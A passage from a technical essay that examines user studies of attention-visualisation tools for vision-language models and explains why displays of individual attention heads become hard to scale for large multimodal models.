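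The judgements aren't independent, though, because all the experts examined the same six instances. An obvious instance can produce six correct judgements at once, and a misleading one six errors. If *m* people judge each instance and their results have a correlation of ρ, then *n* judgements are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 36 judgements are worth 36/2.5 = 14.4, and the interval for 75% widens to between 49% and 90%, which includes chance. Jaunet reports the scores by expert rather than by instance, so one can't calculate the actual correlation from them.

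The study provides little evidence that some people read attention better than others. The third expert made one error in 18 judgements and the fifth made nine, but if everyone had the same 75% chance of being correct on every instance, the scores out of six would have a standard deviation of 1.06. The actual standard deviation is 1.05 in both columns with a total of 27.

### What the shortcut score measures

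Nobody knows for certain whether the model took a shortcut in a given instance. Jaunet and colleagues inferred the reference label from the rarity of the answer, so an expert's score measured agreement with a statistic about the dataset. Someone who knows which answers are common in GQA could score well without inspecting any attention heads.

The shortcut score may also overlap with the correctness score, because VisQA's usual criterion counts only wrong answers as shortcuts. Suppose three of the six answers are wrong and all three count as shortcuts. An expert who correctly predicts whether the answer is right in five cases, and says "shortcut" whenever an error seems likely, will also score five for shortcuts. If the experts did this, the two 75% scores partly reflect the same success.

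The choice of instances may have made the task easier too. Jaunet and colleagues chose them partly based on what they had seen in VisQA, and this could favour instances whose attention maps are easy to interpret.

The most serious limitation is that no group worked without the attention views. The experts could also see the photograph, the question and the detector's boxes, which can be enough to predict an error, for example when the detector has drawn no box around the hair dryer. The study shows that experts with VisQA may do better than chance, but it does not show that seeing the attention heads helped them.

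### Prediction with and without explanations

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had already reported an experiment with comparison groups. They recruited 280 paid online workers and used an older VQA model that produces one attention map over the image and one over the question. Each worker got one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 50 images for training and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, and others tried to pick its exact answer from a list of 1,000. Each person could take part only once, because familiarity with the model would have affected a second task.

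After each training image, some workers learned what the model had done. Some also saw an explanation, either the attention maps, a heatmap from a gradient-based method called Grad-CAM, or a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers without the answers themselves. The next table shows test accuracy without any explanation.

| | Correct or wrong | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 58.3% (always "correct") | 31.4% (the most common answer to each question) |
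| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback on 50 images helped workers a great deal. They learned, for example, that the model usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?" and gives the time as "daytime" rather than as a clock time. None of the explanations led to a statistically significant improvement, whether workers saw them throughout, only during training, or only in the test and without feedback.

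In the earlier experiment, people who had only instant feedback reached the same level as people who also had attention maps. So although Jaunet and colleagues note in the VisQA paper that their experts' 75% is similar to the score of people who had both, the similarity doesn't support the use of attention.

Jaunet and colleagues also compare their 61% for predicting the exact answer with the earlier 51%, but warn that the two studies had different participants and different numbers of them. The tasks differed too. At least two of the VisQA questions had only two sensible answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues paired questions with random images for this task, so many questions didn't fit the picture, and workers had to guess the model's answers to questions about things that weren't there, such as an umbrella.

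Expertise could also explain part of the VisQA result. Chandrasekaran and colleagues informally tried a shorter version without feedback, in which a VQA researcher predicted correctness with 80% accuracy and a computer vision researcher who didn't work on VQA reached 60%. These are only two people, but the 20-point gap is as large as any benefit one could hope to get from a display.

The negative result doesn't rule out a small benefit, and lay workers who saw one map per image may not be representative of experts who can compare 136. But more maps also give experts more chances to see a false pattern. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to overfit to the explanations and imagine patterns in them.

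### A more favourable result

In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) did find that attention maps helped, but with a different task. Participants ranked four types of question (action, attribute, object and count) by how well the model answered them. Everyone saw the model's top five answers with their probabilities, and half also saw an attention map. Each of the four groups had ten people, who went through 100 trials in blocks of four and gave a new ranking after every block.

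The researchers measured how well these rankings correlated with the model's actual accuracy on each type. If they used Spearman's correlation, a ranking with two neighbouring types swapped would score 0.8, and one with both the top two and the bottom two swapped would score 0.6.

| Model | Without attention maps | With attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Older attention model | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| Transformer with 12 heads per layer | 0.611 | 0.921 |

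The improvement for the older model was not significant (*p* = 0.07). For the transformer, Alipour and colleagues report *p* = 3.7 × 10⁻⁸. Such a small value from two groups of ten people suggests that the test treated successive blocks as independent, although the same people produced them.

It is also unclear how the participants could have learned the ranking so well. The transformer answered 88.4% of action questions and 86.6% of attribute questions correctly, and 25 examples of each are far too few to observe such a small difference. The participants may have ranked action questions first because the maps for those questions looked more convincing, or because they expected those questions to be easier.

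Even if the benefit is real, it comes from a map that averages all 12 heads, so it is a reason to show users some attention, but not to show them each head separately.

### What the experts liked

At the end of the VisQA sessions, all six experts named the attention heatmap and its interactions as the most useful feature. They said the head filter made the analysis faster. One expert started with the first language-to-vision layer to check whether the model had found everything it needed to answer the question. Two experts felt overwhelmed at first but gradually learned where to look.

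The four experts who found the head statistics least useful mainly had trouble understanding them. The other two used them to check whether a head behaved unusually. The experts thus preferred the detailed view of a single instance to the head statistics, the only view that puts the instance in the context of the dataset.

Yet the experts also wanted to know whether a pattern recurs, and they considered instance selection the tool's main limitation. They asked for a way to find instances with similar attention in the selected head, and for quick ways to switch to a similar picture or to the same question with another picture. They also asked for the display of head influence discussed earlier.

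These preferences don't show that the heatmap made the experts' predictions more accurate. To find out, one would have to record which views an expert used before each judgement and compare the results.

There is even less evidence for the later tools. Aflalo and colleagues write that VL-InterpreT's heatmaps help users identify why a model fails, but they support this with their own case studies rather than a user study. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues likewise present only case studies of LVLM-Interpret.

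When developers do test a tool with users, they often measure how pleasant it is to use. In *ViT-Explainer*, for example, Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) built an animated walkthrough of a vision transformer for image classification. Six computer science students rated it on two questionnaires. The average score was 90.42 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, which measures ease of use, and 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 7 on the NASA Task Load Index, which measures effort and strain.

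The average is low partly because using a website involves little physical demand (1.33). Mental demand, which matters more here, was 4.00. The students rated their own performance at 6.33 out of 7, but Hernandez and colleagues didn't test whether the students could predict the model's behaviour. A student who confidently misread the attention maps could have given the same ratings.

### Isolating the benefit of separate heads

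A better study would give every participant the same introduction and the same feedback on practice instances, since feedback alone can have a large effect. It would then assign participants at random to four groups:

| What the group sees | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Photograph, question and detected boxes | Measures what people can predict without attention |
| The same, plus one map averaged over all heads | Measures the benefit of any attention display |
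| The same, plus separate maps for every head | Measures the additional benefit of individual heads |
| The same, plus separate maps from a differently trained model | Tests whether people learn about this model or only about the instance |

The last group's maps are a placebo. They look plausible and have the right rows and columns, but they don't describe the model participants have to predict. If these maps help as much as the real ones, people are probably using them to judge how difficult the question is.

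Researchers should label shortcuts based on the model's behaviour. For the knife question, a participant could examine a photograph with the knife at the bottom, then predict the model's answer for one with the knife at the top. A participant who suspects a shortcut would expect the same answer to both, and the researchers can run the model to check. Participants could also predict how pruning a chosen set of heads will change the answer, compared with pruning random heads from the same layers.

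The main obstacle is recruiting enough participants. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 326 independent judgements per group. If each person judges six instances and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, this rises to 407 judgements, or 68 people per group. Few laboratories could recruit 272 experts for two hours each.

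A study can use fewer participants if each person judges each instance twice, first from the photograph, question and boxes, and again after working with their group's display. The first judgement serves as a baseline for the second. The group without attention maps needs the same extra time, because people may improve just by thinking longer. Each participant should also receive a different random selection of instances, so that one unusual picture can't shift the result for a whole group.

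## Where the interfaces stop scaling

At five seconds per map, a user can look through the small LXMERT variant's 136 attention maps in about 11 minutes. The full model's 408 maps take 34 minutes. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and its 1,024 maps would take 85 minutes at the same speed. That estimate is probably low, because each map is several hundred times larger than one from LXMERT.

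### More heads than a user can open

Jaunet and colleagues loaded models as large as the full LXMERT into VisQA. They noticed that summaries and filters became more important as the number of heads grew, and expected the overview to become tedious because each head gets fewer pixels. Enlarging the diagram helps for a while, but they name screen space as VisQA's final limit. For larger models, such as the single-stream UNITER-large, they propose filtering the heads before display, for example by k-number.

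If the heads filled a full-HD screen (1,920 × 1,080 pixels), each of the 136 could have a square 123 pixels wide. With 408 heads the squares would be 71 pixels wide, and with 1,024 heads 45 pixels. Even on half the screen, 1,024 squares would be 32 pixels wide, which is large enough to see and click. The harder problem is choosing among 1,024 heads when one colour per head gives the user little to go on.

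Text-only language models can be even larger. Neuronpedia's page for Llama 3.3 70B lists a head in layer 77 and another numbered 63. Numbering starts at 0, so the model has at least 78 × 64 = 4,992 heads if every layer has the same number. If a full screen showed them all, each would get a square 20 pixels wide. Neuronpedia's finder lists only the top eight by a chosen measure.

### From 36 regions to thousands of image tokens

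Jaunet and colleagues chose heatmaps for single heads because they knew the input size in advance. Most VQA systems that use the Faster R-CNN detector have at most 36 regions, and questions are short. At 20 pixels per cell, a map for the 13-token knife question measures 260 × 720 pixels, which leaves enough room for labels. The published version of VisQA doesn't support models without an object detector, because they have many more image tokens.

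In LLaVA-1.5, a typical case, the vision encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, which gives 576 image tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). At 20 pixels per row, a matrix of the image tokens alone would be more than ten screens high. Fitting it on one screen would make each row less than 2 pixels high, too small to label or click.

Suppose the prompt and question add 74 text tokens, for a total of 650. The number of attention weights in all the heads is then

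$$1{,}024 \times 650^2 = 432{,}640{,}000$$

At two bytes each, the attention weights take up 0.87 GB. Displayed at one pixel per weight, they would fill 209 full-HD screens. Nearly half of them are always zero because tokens can't attend to later ones, but the rest would still fill more than 100 screens.

The small LXMERT variant produces about 80,000 attention weights for the knife question. LLaVA produces about 5,400 times as many, because it has 7.5 times as many heads and its average attention map has about 720 times as many cells. Most of this growth comes from the larger number of tokens.

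Newer models don't necessarily use more tokens for one image. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B merges each block of four neighbouring tokens from a 448 × 448 pixel image into one, which leaves 256. In *CoVeR* (2026), which tests models on several views of a scene, Qwen3-VL-8B uses 300 tokens per image, but 12 views take 3,600. *Script* (2025) gives 2,880 tokens for a high-resolution image in LLaVA-NeXT and 10,816 for a 64-frame video in LLaVA-Video.

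The next table shows how the size of the maps depends on these counts. It uses 74 text tokens and 1,024 heads throughout, although the actual models differ, so that only the number of image tokens varies.

| Input | Image tokens | Attention weights | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B, one view | 256 | 112 million | 0.22 GB |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one image | 300 | 143 million | 0.29 GB |
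| LLaVA-1.5, one image | 576 | 433 million | 0.87 GB |
| LLaVA-NeXT, one high-resolution image | 2,880 | 8.9 billion | 18 GB |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 12 views | 3,600 | 13.8 billion | 28 GB |
| LLaVA-Video, 64 frames | 10,816 | 121 billion | 243 GB |

High-resolution input also makes the heatmaps harder to read. LLaVA-NeXT splits an image into up to four tiles and adds a reduced version of the whole picture, as *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) describes. A knife in the photograph therefore appears in both a tile and the reduced version. A head may attend to either copy or both. A user who sees the heatmap for only one copy could wrongly conclude that the head does not attend to the knife.

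### One answer or a whole reply

LXMERT produces its answer in a single pass, so there are only 136 maps to inspect. An LVLM adds a row to each head's map for every token it generates. With the 650-token input, a reply of 100 tokens adds 72 million weights, or 0.14 GB. A reply of 1,000 tokens adds 1.2 billion, or 2.4 GB, which is more than ten times as much because each new row is longer than the one before.

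Each head produces a separate heatmap over the image for every token in the reply. In a model with 1,024 heads, even the short reply "The man's shirt is yellow" produces at least 5,120 heatmaps, because it has at least five tokens. A 100-token reply produces 102,400. LVLM-Interpret, by Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, lets the user narrow these down by word, head and layer, but it doesn't indicate which of the thousands of combinations are worth opening.

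A tool also has to match the rows with the right words. The model predicts "yellow" while processing the preceding token, "is", so the weights that contributed to this prediction are in the row for "is". The row for "yellow" shows which tokens the model used to predict the next token. If a tool confuses the two rows, the heatmap may still look plausible.

Longer replies also make it harder to compare runs. VisQA can subtract two attention maps if their tokens line up. But an LVLM might answer "The shirt is yellow" in one run and "He is wearing a yellow shirt" in another, so the rows no longer correspond. A tool could instead feed the first reply to the model in both runs and compare the weights. The rows would then line up, but in the second run they would belong to a reply the model might not have given.

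### Weights that the software doesn't return

All of these displays need numbers from inside the model, but someone who uses a closed model through the developer's servers normally receives only its output. Luger and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, could study any head in Claude Haiku 3.5, but the public demonstration of their tool, HeadVis, includes only some of them, so outsiders cannot choose which heads to check. The demonstration includes every head in Google's openly available Gemma 3 1B.

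Open models don't always provide attention weights either, because fast attention programs avoid storing them. *Attention backends*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for the transformers library, explains that basic attention builds the entire attention matrix in memory, which slows the model down. The faster versions perform the same computation in a different order. FlashAttention-2, for example, works through the matrix in small blocks.

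The earlier example with "knife", "top" and "photo" shows how this is possible. The exponentials of the scores were 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and the values were 0, 10 and 0. A program can first process "knife" and "top" and keep two running totals. The exponentials add up to 1 + 7.39 = 8.39, and the exponentials times the values add up to 7.39 × 10 = 73.9. For "photo", the program adds 2.72 to the first total, which makes it 11.11, and nothing to the second, because the value for "photo" is 0. Dividing 73.9 by 11.11 gives 6.7, the same output as before. The program never calculates the weight of 0.67 that a heatmap would display for "top".

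According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the library returns attention weights only if the user sets output_attentions. The default attention method, SDPA, may not support this option. Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa (#28802)* warns that the library will fall back to its slower basic version, both for this option and for masking heads. Displaying attention weights or experimenting on heads can therefore mean giving up the faster method.

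FlashAttention can return attention weights, but this option is off by default. Its documentation, as reproduced in Context7's *flash attention*, describes the option as meant for testing and doesn't guarantee that the returned values are scaled correctly. A heatmap with the wrong scale could still show which patch has the most weight, but k-numbers and comparisons between heads would be unreliable.

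Developers can work around these problems. Hugging Face lets them switch between attention methods without reloading the model, so a tool can generate the reply with a fast method and then reprocess it with the basic one. They can also write their own attention function, which could return the weights or flatten selected heads.

The second run needs a lot of memory if it keeps every map, but a tool can process one layer at a time and keep only the rows it needs. For the 650-token input, one layer takes 27 MB, and the last token's rows in all 1,024 heads take only 1.3 MB. But for the 64-frame video, one layer takes 7.6 GB.

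Software updates can also break access to attention weights. After an update to version 5 of the transformers library, CLIP, the vision model LLaVA-1.5 relies on, stopped returning them even when users asked for them. A later code change, *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned (#43657)*, corrected the error. The language model's attention wasn't affected, but a tool that combined it with the vision encoder's attention would have needed the fix.

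### Showing fewer heads

Filtering heads makes the overview manageable, but it hides any head that the filter doesn't select. On Neuronpedia's page for Llama 3.3 70B, six of the eight heads shown are in layers 76 and 77. The list doesn't show whether the ninth head scores almost as high as the eighth. The available measures, such as attention entropy and the induction score, describe attention patterns rather than effects on the answer. Rankings of visual heads can also change greatly depending on which tokens' attention one measures.

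VisQA's k-number filter would also need new bands. In a row of 650 tokens, the most focused band (below 12%) allows up to 77 tokens instead of four, enough to cover a large object or several small ones. The 1/32 boundary from the work on BERT would be more useful here than in LXMERT because it corresponds to 20 tokens.

Searching for a particular connection loses less information than ranking heads generally. If the user wants to find heads that connect the word "knife" with a visible knife, it makes sense to hide the rest. But VisQA's search uses a single cell of the attention matrix, and in LLaVA the image of a knife may cover a dozen patches. The tool would have to let the user mark all of these patches and then add up their weights.

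Averaging over heads spares users from having to choose one, but it can hide strong attention in a single head. Suppose one of the 32 heads in a layer puts 0.60 of its attention on the knife and the other 31 put 0.01 there. The average for the knife is 0.03. If all 32 heads put 0.20 on an attention sink in the corner of the image, the corner averages 0.20 and looks about seven times as important as the knife.

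Yang and colleagues averaged over only LLaVA's visually sensitive heads to find relevant regions. This preserves more of the visual signal, but the result depends on how the heads are chosen, and the average still can't show which head is responsible.

### Grouping image patches

For models without an object detector, Jaunet and colleagues suggest dividing the image into regions and combining the tokens in each. Grouping LLaVA-1.5's 24 × 24 patches into 4 × 4 blocks gives 36 regions, the same number as in LXMERT. A heatmap with 36 image columns fits on the screen again, and the user can label and click its cells.

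Adding up attention weights by block hides where the attention falls within each block. Suppose a knife covers three of a block's 16 patches, and a head gives those three a weight of 0.10 each and the other 13 a weight of zero. The block's total is 0.30. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all 16 patches, at about 0.019 each, produces the same total, so the display doesn't show whether a head attends to the knife or to the whole corner of the table. If the knife crosses the border between two blocks, its weight is split between two cells, and focused attention looks spread out.

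A tool could draw the regions around objects instead of using a fixed grid, but it would need a detector or a segmentation model. If that model misses a knife, the display merges the knife's patches with the background. The mistake resembles the error in VisQA's main case study, but here LLaVA still receives the patches and may use them correctly, so the user might blame LLaVA for a mistake in the display.

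InternVL3.5 merges image tokens before the language model receives them, so a display with 256 cells shows every image token that the language model's heads can attend to. The resolution is lower, however, because each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, compared with 14 × 14 in LLaVA-1.5.

Some methods go further and discard image tokens to make the model faster. *Don't Ask the LLM* keeps 192, 128 or 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens. With 64 image tokens and 74 text tokens, the 1,024 maps would have 20 million weights instead of 433 million. But this changes the model's input as well as the display. If the discarded patches matter, the model may give a different answer, and the user would not be inspecting the computation that produced the original one.

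### Computing the displays in advance

HeadVis avoids long waits by doing most of its computation in advance. A program runs the model on a collection of texts and saves statistics and selected passages for each head, so the browser only has to load these files. Lin and Chanin can offer their large collection of heads this way because the user needs only one head's data at a time.

The instructions that Luger and colleagues published with the code recommend saving only the largest attention weights in each row, or those above a threshold, because full matrices make the files too large. If a tool stored the 20 largest weights in each of LLaVA's 650 rows, it would keep about 3% of the weights. These may hold nearly all of a focused head's attention, but they hold only about 3% of the attention in a row that spreads it evenly over 650 tokens, and the display would show the rest as zero. The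 tool therefore has to calculate measures such as entropy before it discards the small weights.

The larger loss is that users can't test their own examples. Two functions that Luger and colleagues used internally are missing from the open release:

| Missing function | How they used it |
|---|---|
| Typing in a new text and viewing a head's attention on it | To test whether "Europe" attended to the one country in a list that wasn't European |
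| Ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens | To find the earlier head that had connected "a" with "chikumbuso" |

The code has a placeholder for the typed-text function, but users have to write the part that runs the model. Feature analysis requires further server code. Luger and colleagues suggest asking Anthropic's Claude to write the missing programs. They don't maintain the released code, so users have to maintain these programs themselves.

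The missing ranking function is similar to VisQA's filter for a single cell. It is difficult to recreate from the saved files because each head's file has its own selection of passages and may not include the one the user is reading. A small live component can restore the function by running the model again on that passage and returning the chosen pair's weight in every head, which is only 1,024 numbers for a model the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

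### Scripts without an interface

Researchers can also skip the display and extract the numbers they need with a script. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLM-Lens, a toolkit for doing this. It supports 16 base models and more than 30 variants, all of them open. According to Sheta and colleagues, each earlier toolkit for interpreting vision-and-language models supported only one model and was hard to extend. LVLM-Interpret is among the tools they cite, although Ben Melech Stan and colleagues describe its methods as applicable to any LVLM with a transformer as its language model. Both can be true, because a general method may still need new code for every model.

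To use VLM-Lens, a researcher writes a short configuration file that names the model, the images, the question and the layers of interest. The toolkit attaches a function called a hook to each chosen layer. When the model runs, the hook copies the layer's output into a database, along with the image path and the question. VLM-Lens also provides a separate software setup for each model, since models often need incompatible versions of the same libraries.

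In one demonstration, Sheta and colleagues used questions about pictures of simple objects, such as "The big brown shiny thing is in what shape?" They averaged the hidden vectors of all input tokens in a layer and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from this average. As a control, they trained a second probe on randomly shuffled answers. Among the eight models they compared, probes for Qwen-7b and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect on many types of question. The probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better than the control.

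Such a comparison is hard to make in an interface built around one model. But averaging over tokens discards where the information was, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe has found. Neither of the paper's two demonstrations examines individual heads. A researcher could use hooks to study heads, but would first have to switch off any fast attention method that doesn't produce the weights for a hook to copy.

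A script also finds only what its author has told it to look for. Luger and colleagues encourage researchers to spend a few hours browsing heads because some intuitions come only from looking. For VQA, a researcher could use a script for the first search and a display for browsing. The script might run LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 questions and save one number per head for each question, such as the attention on the object the question asks about. These numbers would take up about 20 MB, whereas the full attention maps would take up almost 9 TB. The researcher could then open the instances in which a head departs most from its usual behaviour, and rerun the model to see their full maps.
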